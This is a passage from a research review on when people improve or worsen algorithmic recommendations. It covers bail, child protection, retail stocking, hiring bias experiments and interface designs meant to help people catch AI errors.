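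Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than at random, and random choices could have lowered the misconduct rate.

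The better judges would have been hard to identify in advance. They resembled their colleagues in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience, although far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants with similar risk scores and recorded characteristics. The remaining difference was how they used information the algorithm did not have.

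To test whether judges benefited from information outside the recorded data, the researchers built a model of each group that predicted its release decisions from that data alone. Each model imitates a judge who keeps to her usual habits but ignores whatever else she learns about the defendant. The better judges outperformed their model, so the additional information must have helped them. The other judges did worse than theirs, which suggests that they would have decided better without the additional information.

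The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to the aggravating factors that court officers had noted. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they also released fewer of the next, unrelated defendants, whereas the better judges did not. NBER's chart shows the weaker judges' release rate falling by about 12 percentage points at its lowest, and the extra detentions did not detectably reduce misconduct.

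In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances. The better judges also made more use of conditions such as drug treatment or counselling, while the weaker ones more often demanded money for bail. If treatment itself prevents misconduct, some of the better judges' advantage may come from the treatment they arranged rather than from choosing whom to release.

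Judges who do badly on this measure do not seem to do so because they are pursuing some other goal, such as preventing violent crime rather than missed hearings. The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only new arrests for violent crime, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The law also forbids bail judges in this city to consider anything except the risk of misconduct. The judge's task was therefore almost identical to the algorithm's, which is an unfavourable setting for human discretion.

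### Child-protection workers and the risk score

Call screeners in Allegheny County have broader aims than bail judges, and they hear an account of the family that isn't in any database. After a technical fault showed screeners the wrong scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores the tool should have produced and compared them with the ones displayed. The researchers could do this for every scored referral, whether or not it was investigated, so they had a benchmark that did not depend on the screeners' decisions.

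Screeners opened investigations into 66% of all referrals that the tool labelled as mandatory investigations, but only 57% of those it labelled that way by mistake. They also compensated for scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they opened investigations into almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. The investigators, who never saw the scores, then accepted more than half of the underscored cases for services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

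Screeners could have done this without noticing the fault. They could still consult the county's records, which held the correct facts even when the tool had read them as zeros, and they had learned to interpret those records before the tool existed. They may have based their decisions on those records. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff who have always worked with the score would do as well.

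The correction was also incomplete. Screeners still investigated more than half of the families whom the tool had wrongly labelled, and they showed little sign of discounting inflated scores below the highest range. The recalculated score came from the same tool with the right data, so screeners who moved towards it were offsetting a data error. This doesn't prove that they could judge risk better than the tool when it has correct data.

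Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, report a randomised trial of a working tool in Colorado, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random selection of the families, they could consult a risk score similar to Allegheny County's, which they were free to disregard. Teams looked at the score in at least 73% of these decisions.

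Children whose case teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group. Hospital records make this outcome measurable whether or not anyone investigated a child's family. Access to the score did not change the overall rate of investigation. Teams investigated more of the children who suffered harm and fewer of those in better health, but not by following the score, since they did not investigate more of the high-scoring children.

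Judging by their notes, the teams paid more attention to things like family structure and recent changes in the family's circumstances when the score was available. Grimon and Mills think the score saved them the work of piecing together the family's history and left more time for the current allegation. But the score estimates a child's risk, whereas a team needs to know how much an investigation would reduce that risk. A family whose risk is high but stable may gain less from a visit than one whose situation has just got worse.

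The trial compared teams that had the score with teams that did not, so the 21% does not show that people did better than the algorithm would have done alone. Legal and practical obstacles prevented the trial from including a group of families for whom the algorithm made the decisions, so Grimon and Mills estimated limits on how well it could have performed without the teams. They also checked whether the teams should have relied on it slightly more. From both analyses, they conclude that people with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This is the opposite of the bail results, though the estimates depend on more assumptions than the randomised comparison.

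### Stocking decisions at a parts retailer

Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole studied a car-parts retailer that supplies nearly half a million different parts, although an average store has room for only 25,000. A statistical model recommends which parts each store should stock, and a handful of managers can overrule it. In their own summary, FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, they report that managers overrode about 48% of the recommendations in one product category. They classed 53% of all decisions as right and 38% as overrides that the managers probably should not have made. In the other 10%, managers left a recommendation alone when they might have improved it. (The shares are rounded.)

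These numbers fit the formula if each decision is treated as a choice between stocking a part and not stocking it. Managers overrode 48% of all recommendations, correctly in about 10% of all cases and mistakenly in 38%, so q, the share of overrides that were correct, was roughly 0.21. The wrong recommendations were the 10% that managers corrected and the 10% that they let stand, so the model was right about 80% of the time. Final accuracy is then 0.80 + 0.48 × (2 × 0.21 − 1), or 0.52, close to the reported 53%. Overrides chosen at random would have had a q of about 0.20.

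By this estimate, the managers overrode far too often and were barely better than chance at picking out wrong recommendations. The estimate is rough because a store has no sales figures for parts it doesn't stock, and the researchers describe the mistaken overrides only as likely mistakes.

The managers did improve the stocking of parts with volatile demand and of new parts with little sales history, for which the model had less information. But they barely concentrated their overrides on these parts. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, which would raise an override rate of 48% to only about 50%.

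Some overrides reflected pressure rather than knowledge. Many of the stores belong to independent owners, who tend to be careful with cash and to regard the model as a sales ploy. In 37% of their overrides for these stores, managers removed a part the model had recommended, compared with 7% for company-owned stores. Many of the removed parts would probably have sold.

Another experiment, at an American car parts chain, had a better result. Kesavan and colleagues (2025), whose work appears in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, found that profits rose by 4.92% on average when people could adjust the forecasts that fed into an inventory algorithm. This is closer to process control than to an override, since staff changed an input and the algorithm still calculated the order. The benefit was greatest for products with high margins, short sales histories and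 large suppliers. Kesavan and colleagues also point out that forecast accuracy is not enough to judge such a system, because a small error on a profitable part can cost more than a large one on a cheap part.

### Giving every recommendation the same weight

People can fail to make good use of useful private information. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan et al., 2025) describes "naïve advice weighting", in which people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using roughly the same weights whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't.

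Take a sales planner who gives equal weight to the algorithm and to herself:

| | Algorithm's forecast | Planner's own forecast | Actual sales | Planner's final forecast | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She knows of a promotion | 100 | 140 | 140 | 120 | 20 |
| She knows nothing extra | 100 | 90 | 100 | 95 | 5 |

When the user knows about the promotion, she follows the algorithm too closely, moving only halfway to 140 when she should move to 140. When she has no additional knowledge, she should leave the forecast alone, but she lowers it anyway and so doesn't follow the algorithm closely enough.

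Whether she improves on the algorithm overall depends on how often she knows something it doesn't. For products with a promotion, she cuts the error from 40 to 20. For the rest, she raises it from 0 to 5. If promotions affect half of the products, her average error is 12.5, against 20 for the algorithm. If they affect only one product in twenty, her average error is 5.75, against 2 for the algorithm. She breaks even when one product in five has a promotion. A different fixed weight would shift the break-even point, but no fixed weight is right for products both with and without a promotion.

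Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the idea in an online experiment in which people predicted demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's forecasts. Participants did tend to use constant weights, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a further experiment, telling people which inputs the algorithm used, but not how it combined them, reduced the error by 25%, apparently because people could see which of their own facts the algorithm had already used. Another intervention, which encouraged participants to stop averaging and to depart from the forecast only on the basis of their private information, reduced the error by 34%.

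Constant weighting would also explain why Sele and Chugunova's participants adjusted bad estimates no more often than good ones. Judges may also give their own impressions a constant weight. A judge who does this will override the algorithm whenever her impression is strong enough, whether it comes from the defendant's history of addiction or from an alarming case she heard the day before.

### Human-AI combinations across many experiments

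Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They measured differences in Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two average scores in standard deviations. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people with AI performed worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35.

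The same three researchers had found a similar pattern in 2024, using 370 results from 106 experiments with mostly older systems. Combinations of people and AI were 0.64 ahead of people alone but 0.23 behind the better of people or AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) breaks down the latter figure. Where people were better than the AI at a task, the combination was 0.46 ahead of people alone, and where the AI was better, it was 0.54 behind the AI alone. The losses came in decision tasks, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes, while content-creation tasks showed gains.

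The override formula suggests one reason for this split. A weaker algorithm makes more errors, so an override is more likely to replace a wrong recommendation, even if the person is bad at choosing which ones to override. People who are good at a task are probably also better at recognising a bad answer to it. When the AI is more accurate than the person, most of the recommendations people override were already right.

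Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results in experiments where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. They treat this finding as exploratory, because those experiments may also have differed in other ways. In most override arrangements, by contrast, the algorithm and the decision-maker answer the same question, and one of the answers is discarded.

The pooled figures call for some caution. The shortfall of 0.35 comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without the eight most unusual ones. AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The results combine accuracy with speed and creative quality, so they don't directly estimate how good overrides are. In the 2024 review, the shortfall disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023, but it reappears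 in the newer, larger collection.

Most experiments are also short. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) found in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance addressed how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. A clinician may check every alert in the first month and hardly any by the end of the year, or she may gradually learn which ones to distrust.

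### When overriding adds value

Overriding helps when decision-makers do it mainly in cases where they have relevant information that the algorithm lacks. It can also help when the algorithm uses faulty data, as in Allegheny County, or when its target is narrower than the purpose of the decision, as in the Colorado trial. When the algorithm performs well and the person has nothing to add, it is usually best to leave the recommendation alone.

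The algorithm's confidence can show where human judgement is likely to be useful. In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) conclude that the AI should decide the cases it is confident about and people should decide the uncertain ones. People gave confident AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they overestimated the precision of their own information. Once cases were divided this way, showing people the AI's predictions brought almost no further benefit.

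Uncertainty is an imperfect guide to when overrides help. Managers at the parts retailer did best where demand was volatile, but Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, found nearly the opposite in a field experiment with about 1,888 retail products. Human changes to machine forecasts helped most at long horizons with low uncertainty, and least at short horizons with high uncertainty. The results are compatible if the uncertainty had different sources. A manager who knows why demand is about to change can improve a forecast, but she has no advantage over the model when demand is simply erratic.

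Inconsistencies in the algorithm's output are another useful cue. The special issue's introduction also describes a loan-evaluation experiment in which evaluators working with an algorithm did better than either the evaluators or the algorithm alone under all four conditions. The evaluators contributed most when they treated contradictions in the algorithm's output as a reason to override it.

An organisation can also screen overrides. At the online fashion retailer Zalando, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues found that blocking human interventions raised profits on average. Interventions did the most damage for products where the researchers had predicted poor results from intervening, and the damage shrank as the predicted results improved. The firm could therefore block the least promising interventions and allow others.

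Restricting everyone's overrides equally would also restrict the people who override well. Angelova and colleagues argue that the right policy depends on individual skill, since most judges in their city would do better to follow the algorithm and a few would do worse. Override frequency is little help in identifying the skilled ones. In research they cite, hiring managers who overrode test-based recommendations most often ended up with worse hires, but the good and bad bail judges overrode at similar rates. An employer has to compare results instead, which is difficult without something like the random assignment of cases in court. If an agency gives its hardest cases to its most experienced caseworkers, their overrides may look worse than those of a beginner with an easy caseload.

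## Do people correct biased recommendations?

Call screeners in Allegheny County partly corrected for wrong scores without being warned about them, probably because the county's records contradicted the scores. A biased algorithm treats one group worse than another for reasons unrelated to the purpose of the decision. This is harder to catch because each recommendation can look reasonable. In experiments, people have mostly failed to correct such bias. In agencies and courts, people's decisions have sometimes been less unequal than the recommendations and sometimes more unequal, and a smaller inequality does not prove that anyone noticed the bias.

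### Why bias is hard to notice

Bias in recommendations is hard to notice in a small number of cases. Suppose a system recommends interviews for 60% of applicants from one group and 40% of equally qualified applicants from another. A recruiter who sees ten applicants from each group can expect six recommendations for the first and four for the second. But a system that recommended half of all applicants at random, regardless of group, would also produce a gap of two or more in either direction about half the time. With 100 applicants from each group, chance alone would produce a gap of 20 or more less than 1% of the time. Few recruiters keep a tally that long, and when several recruiters share the applicants, each sees only some of the recommendations.

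Checking individual cases doesn't solve the problem of biased recommendations, because a recruiter who doubts a rejection will usually find some weakness in the applicant's record that seems to justify it. Checking is more useful for a pilot who doubts a fire warning and can look at other instruments.

A decision-maker can pass on the algorithm's bias, remove it, or add her own. She can add bias even when the algorithm is fair. If a system recommends releasing 60% of defendants in each of two groups, and a judge overrides a tenth of those releases in one group and a fifth in the other, she releases 54% and 48%, a six-point gap caused entirely by her overrides. A decision-maker may also do several of these at once, for example by removing a bias against women while favouring applicants of her own nationality.

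### Hiring and lending with a discriminatory system

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether disclosing a bias makes it easier to resist. In their study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, they first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to play applicants. Each applicant added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and played a trust game, as one for repaying a loan. In the game, the applicant received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to send back to the lender.

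The researchers then trained algorithms to predict which applicants would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality among its inputs, and a "fair" version left them out. The generic version strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans.

Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third decided alone, a third used the fair system and a third used the generic one. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers warned users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed a separate grade for each characteristic, including gender and nationality, so users didn't have to infer the bias from many cases.

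Participants did not follow either system closely. Even when two applicants' overall grades differed by two steps, participants chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one.

Even so, the advice affected who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone favoured women over men, users of the fair system favoured neither, and users of the generic system favoured men. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair system did not reduce bias by nationality.

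Before making any choices, 60% of the professionals said they preferred German applicants, and both Germans and Italians leaned towards their compatriots. These preferences influenced decisions about as much with either system as without one. Participants therefore passed on some of the generic system's bias and added some of their own whichever system they used. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

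Financial incentives may partly explain why participants did not treat the discriminatory system with special suspicion. Most would have earned more by following either system on every pair, and the generic models, which discriminated, were somewhat more accurate than the fair ones, at about 91% against 85% in the researchers' own checks.

Interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers from the experiment suggest that similar pressures exist at work. These professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. Thirteen volunteers can't show how common these attitudes are, but their answers explain how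 someone might knowingly pass on a bias.

### Screening résumés by race

Wilson, Sim and colleagues found a larger shift in an American experiment, reported in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They asked 528 online participants to act as recruiters for 16 occupations. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and other volunteers had rated the qualifications of all four as similar. The fifth was plainly unqualified, which let the researchers discard rounds in which people weren't paying attention. Participants who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick two people from one group and one from the other.

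The recommendations came from a simulation. In the moderate version, the bias matched what the researchers had measured when real language models ranked résumés, or reversed it. In the severe version, the system recommended every candidate from one group and none from the other. For high-status jobs, the results were:

| Recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Participants who picked mostly white candidates |
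|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

With moderate bias, participants reproduced the system's preferences almost exactly. With severe bias, when the system recommended only one race, they still followed it most of the time, but their choices departed from its preferences by 9 or 10 percentage points for high-status jobs and 14 or 15 for low-status jobs. Wilson said in a University of Washington press release, quoted by HR Dive, that people went along with bias unless it was obvious, but her figures suggest that they usually went along with obvious bias too.

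Participants' opinions of the recommendations were a poor guide to how much the recommendations influenced them. Those who called the recommendations unimportant still changed their choices by 49 percentage points on average when severe bias went against common stereotypes about race and status, though they barely changed their choices when it matched those stereotypes. Taking a test of unconscious associations before the task appeared to increase the selection of candidates who defied the stereotypes by about 13%, but no individual comparison was statistically significant.

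Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that people cannot adequately identify and mitigate such bias. The experiment supports this for people in a hurry with little at stake. But the qualified candidates were about equally good, so using the advice to break a tie was sensible, and no single choice was a mistake. The measures of appropriate reliance described earlier would not detect any failure, because they count only recommendations that are right or wrong for a particular case. A professional recruiter with more time might look for further differences between the candidates, or might also use the advice to break the tie.

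Wilson and colleagues note that earlier experiments disagree about whether people amplify or reduce an algorithm's bias. Their result is unusual because participants showed no significant racial preference without advice, so nearly all the inequality in the final choices came from the system.

### What remains after the advice stops

People may carry an algorithm's bias into decisions they later make without it. Kuhl and Bush (2025) tested this in *When Bias Backfires*. Participants chose between pairs of job candidates in three rounds of 20 pairs, and an assistant recommended a candidate only in the second round. Each candidate had a photograph and scores for experience, references, soft skills and education. In every round, 14 of the pairs consisted of a man and a woman. For these pairs, the assistant always recommended the man to some participants and always recommended the woman to the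 others.

The recommended candidate always scored higher than the other on at least one quality. This allowed about half of the participants to receive a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have reversed the recommendation. The explanation might be that the assistant would have chosen the other candidate if her education score had been higher. Such an explanation can be accurate about the scores and still hide that the assistant based its choice on gender.

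Participants followed the advice 70% of the time when the candidates had comparable qualifications, and explanations did not significantly change this. If gender had played no part, the tool would have recommended the same sex 14 times in a row only about once in 8,000 times. Yet only 8 of the 294 participants mentioned any systematic bias when the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything about the tool. Others guessed that it gave extra weight to education, or that it favored the candidate on the left. The question was optional and did not mention bias, so some participants may have noticed the bias without reporting it.

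To measure what persisted, Kuhl and Bush compared the first and third rounds, using only pairs whose total scores were equal:

Bias shift = preference for men after the advice − preference for men before it

Participants who had received recommendations without explanations shifted towards the sex the assistant had favoured, while those who had also received explanations shifted the other way. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations may have provoked people to resist the assistant, perhaps without realising why. Neither group returned to its earlier judgement, and the second group's overcorrection is also a bias.

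Only 130 participants had suitable pairs in both rounds, or a little over 30 for each combination of bias and explanation. The difference between people with and without explanations is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003), but the size of each group's shift is uncertain. The final round came minutes after the advice, in a session that lasted about 28 minutes on average, so it is unknown whether a recruiter would still show the effect a week later. If she did, her decisions would remain biased for some time after the system was withdrawn, and they would be a poor baseline for judging it.

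An algorithm's bias can also combine with one that people already have. In the disease-screening experiment by von Felten and colleagues, 46 users used a tool whose training data contained too many cases of dengue fever. The tool's bias and the users' tendency to ignore the disease's rarity reinforced each other.

### Racial gaps in child-protection screening

The main evidence that people reduce an algorithm's bias comes from Allegheny County. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared the decisions screening staff made with those the algorithm would have made alone. They assumed the algorithm would have ordered an investigation for every child with a score of 15 or more, the range the software then labelled high risk. On that assumption, the share of Black children investigated would have been 20 percentage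 points higher than the share of white children, compared with an actual gap of 9 points.

Shortly before the paper's presentation, the county told the researchers that it used different data for its own analyses, partly because their identification numbers sometimes confused one child with another. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations with the county's new data and found a similar difference:

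| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

In interviews, staff said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for the tool's limits. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes one worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse by the parents, reasoning that a prison term ten years ago had no bearing on the present. If Black parents in the county more often have old convictions, this habit would reduce the racial disparity even if the worker never thought about race. The researchers accept that staff may have reduced the disparity unintentionally.

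Critics have attacked the comparison. County officials called the research "hypothetical" because staff can always override the tool, according to an Associated Press report on the Pulitzer Center's website. City Journal's *Big Data Can Save Kids* objects that the county never uses the tool without human input. This is true, but finding out whether overrides counteract a tool's bias requires estimating what would have happened without them.

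A more serious difficulty is that the gap in staff decisions was only 7.8 points before staff saw any scores. The 7.1-point gap afterwards could mean that they spotted and rejected unfair scores, or that they largely carried on as before. For part of the period, the technical fault also made the software display wrong scores, while the researchers used corrected ones. Some apparent overrides were therefore departures from a score the screener never saw.

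The comparison also depends on the cutoff score. The researchers chose 15 partly because it would have led to about as many investigations as staff actually opened. In the corrected data, however, the tool would have investigated about 59% of the Black and white children, while staff investigated about 47%. Part of the difference between the tool's gap and the staff's may therefore come from comparing a stricter policy with a more lenient one. For the highest scores, which triggered a mandatory investigation, the tool's gap was 11.7 points. In their original data, Cheng and colleagues found that the tool's gap exceeded the staff's at every cutoff they tried, though 15 gave nearly the largest gap.

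Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* claims that introducing the tool reduced the racial gap in investigations, especially among higher-risk referrals. This claim and the finding by Cheng and colleagues can both be right, because the county compares staff decisions before and after the launch, while Cheng and colleagues compare staff decisions with what the tool alone would have decided. The tool alone might have produced a wider gap than staff ever did, and staff who consulted it might still have treated families slightly more equally than before.

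Cheng and colleagues point out that a gap in investigation rates is not necessarily unfair, since children in one group may face greater danger. The accuracy figures do not show whether the tool or staff judged that danger better. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%. After the correction, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for staff, and the researchers no longer claim that either was more accurate. They counted an investigation as correct if a child later entered foster care or was the subject of another report within two months, and both outcomes depend partly on whether the county investigated.

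### Racial gaps in departures from court risk scores

In some American courts, however, judges' overrides seem to have made decisions more racially unequal. Albright studied bail in Kentucky, where judges saw a risk score and a recommendation before deciding whether defendants could go free without paying. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary of her findings, the racial gap in judges' decisions was wider than it would have been under the recommendations alone, and wider than in their earlier decisions without the score.

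Stevenson and Doleac found a related pattern in Virginia, which gives judges a risk score to help them decide which offenders can avoid prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, report that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges would depart from the advice. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences, but Black offenders received longer ones. They take this as a sign that judges may be harsher towards people outside their own group.

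These results are worrying because a risk score is supposed to limit this kind of unequal treatment. If a judge follows recommendations of leniency for white defendants but not for similar Black defendants, the decisions are unequal even though the recommendations were the same. But the departures do not prove prejudice on their own, because judges see facts that the researchers' data leave out. Some of those facts may be more common in one group for reasons unrelated to the judge.

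Other court evidence shows no clear effect in either direction. In the first randomised field trial of a risk score, the judge followed its recommendations 70% of the time, and having the score did not significantly change the judge's error rates for any racial group. Grimon and Mills note that the trial evaluated only one judge. A review of 21 studies, also described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found little evidence that such tools affect racial groups differently, but it also reported a shortage of good research.

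### Telling discernment from chance

Suppose the system that recommends 60% of one group and 40% of another assesses 100 applicants from each, and an unbiased system would recommend 50 from each. Bias then accounts for 10 of the favourable recommendations in the first group and 10 of the unfavourable ones in the second, and the other 180 recommendations are sound.

Now suppose a recruiter flips 10% of all recommendations at random. In the first group, six applicants lose a favourable recommendation and four gain one, which leaves 58%. In the second, four lose one and six gain one, which leaves 42%. The gap falls from 20 points to 16 although nobody detected any bias. A careful recruiter who found four of the biased recommendations, two in each group, and reversed only those would end up with the same percentages:

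| | Random overrides | Well-aimed overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overridden | 20 | 4 |
| Biased recommendations corrected | 2 | 4 |
| Sound recommendations spoiled | 18 | 0 |
| Final selection rates | 58% and 42% | 58% and 42% |

For random overrides in general:

Final gap = recommended gap × (1 − 2 × share of recommendations flipped)

Someone who reversed a random half of the recommendations would eliminate the gap, because each decision would amount to a coin toss. The same arithmetic helps to explain the Joint Research Centre's results. If professionals follow advice only 55% of the time and depart from it at random, a tenth of the gap in the recommendations remains in their decisions. Weak reliance therefore limits the harm from a discriminatory system, but it reduces the influence of a fair system by the same proportion.

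The formula also shows that we can learn little from the Allegheny gap alone about whether staff corrected biased recommendations. Suppose that, regardless of race, staff had dismissed a random 37% of the children whom the tool alone would have investigated and investigated a random 23% of those it would have dismissed. They would have investigated 50.2% of Black children and 43.0% of white children, almost exactly the actual figures. They would also have overturned about 31% of the tool's decisions, and the Associated Press reported that workers disagreed with the scores about a third of the time.

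Overriding at random could also have produced the smaller racial gap, so the gap adds no proof that screeners could tell which recommendations to override. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues' study of the technical fault is good evidence that they did not choose their overrides at random.

A wider gap, like the one in Kentucky, is more informative, because random overrides that ignore race can shrink or even reverse a gap but cannot, on average, widen it. The judges' overrides must therefore have depended on race or on something that differed by race, such as the facts of the cases.

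To find out whether people recognise biased recommendations, an agency would have to record each recommendation, the final decision and the group of the person being assessed, then work out which recommendations the bias had altered. It could rerun the algorithm with the person's race or gender changed, or run a version with the bias removed. Changing only the recorded race may miss bias that enters through related facts, such as a neighbourhood or a history of public assistance. People who recognise bias should override the altered recommendations more often than the others. In the example, the random recruiter overrides 10% of both kinds, while the careful one overrides 20% of the biased recommendations and none of the sound ones.

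Another way to test whether people correct biased recommendations is to randomly assign them a fair or a biased system. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study failed this test because they followed both systems equally. An agency also needs data on outcomes that don't depend on its own decisions. Without it, the agency cannot tell a fairer decision from one that leaves more people in danger.

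The Colorado trial used hospital records to measure harm. Without the score, teams investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after Grimon and Mills accounted for differences in risk. With it, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children, and the researchers could not detect any resulting increase in harm. The score seems to have reduced the teams' bias. In the researchers' simulations, teams with the score also corrected the algorithm, investigating Hispanic and low-income families less disproportionately than it would have done alone. Black children made up only 4% of the sample, so Grimon and Mills urge caution about the findings for them.

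## Which interface designs help people catch errors?

An agency often cannot tell which of its staff override well, but it can change what all of them see on the screen. Some designs only change how often people override. More overriding leads to fewer wrong acceptances (following a faulty recommendation) but more wrong rejections (overriding a sound one), and less overriding has the opposite effect. A design that helps people tell faulty recommendations from sound ones can reduce both errors. Most of the designs below have shifted the balance between the two errors more than they have reduced the total.

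### The effort of correcting

Workplace software often makes it easier to accept a recommendation than to reject it, as in Allegheny County, where the software pre-selects the tool's preferred option. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured the effect of making rejection slightly more work. They showed 2,784 online participants in the United States tables from company reports, along with greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from them, and asked whether each figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong. To reject a figure, half of the participants only had to mark it as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

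Each participant checked ten figures, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which were wrong. Participants who had to supply the right value accepted more of both the wrong and the right figures. Their raw accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

The extra typing therefore changed which mistakes people made without clearly changing how many. With a different algorithm the total could change too. If A is the share of recommendations that are right:

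Change in accuracy = A × fall in wrong-rejection rate − (1 − A) × rise in wrong-acceptance rate

Suppose that making overrides more laborious lowers the override rate by 5 percentage points for both correct and faulty recommendations. If the algorithm is right 90% of the time, overall accuracy rises by 4 points, because there are nine correct recommendations for every faulty one. But staff also leave more of the algorithm's errors uncorrected, and on a child-protection hotline those could include cases of endangered children.

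Many organisations require a written reason for every override but let staff accept a recommendation with one click. The written reason can record information only the staff member had, gives a supervisor something to review, and may discourage overrides based on a passing impression. But the requirement also makes more work for someone who has found an error than for someone who accepts without checking. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would behave like their study's participants if rejecting a recommendation meant more paperwork, but leave the question open.

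Requiring a reason for accepting a recommendation as well as for overriding it would remove the imbalance, but it would take much more time. A clinician who sees 100 recommendations a day, overrides ten, and takes 30 seconds to write a reason would spend 5 minutes a day explaining her overrides and 50 minutes explaining every decision. She would soon use a stock phrase for the acceptances. An agency could instead select a few cases at random, before anyone has decided them, and require a reason for either decision.

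Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag wrong suggestions and another correct them. That would work well for figures in a table, which anyone can look up again, but less well for a hotline, where the screener who doubts a score may be the only person who heard the call.

### Cognitive forcing functions

A cognitive forcing function is an interface step that makes people think before they accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a clinician's first impression. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice. They argued that people seldom examine individual recommendations and instead form a general view of whether to follow the system.

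Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement that was low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one. Each participant tried two versions of the interface. In some versions there was no AI, and in others the suggestion and an explanation appeared at once. The three forcing designs worked as follows:

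- **On demand:** the suggestion appeared only if the user clicked a button.
- **Update:** the user answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer.
- **Wait:** the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds, during which a message said that the AI was processing the image.

These were the results for choosing the ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
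|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

With forcing designs, people accepted wrong AI advice a quarter less often, but they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%, so people seem to have used good advice less as well as bad. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether answering first, waiting or having to ask for advice helps most.

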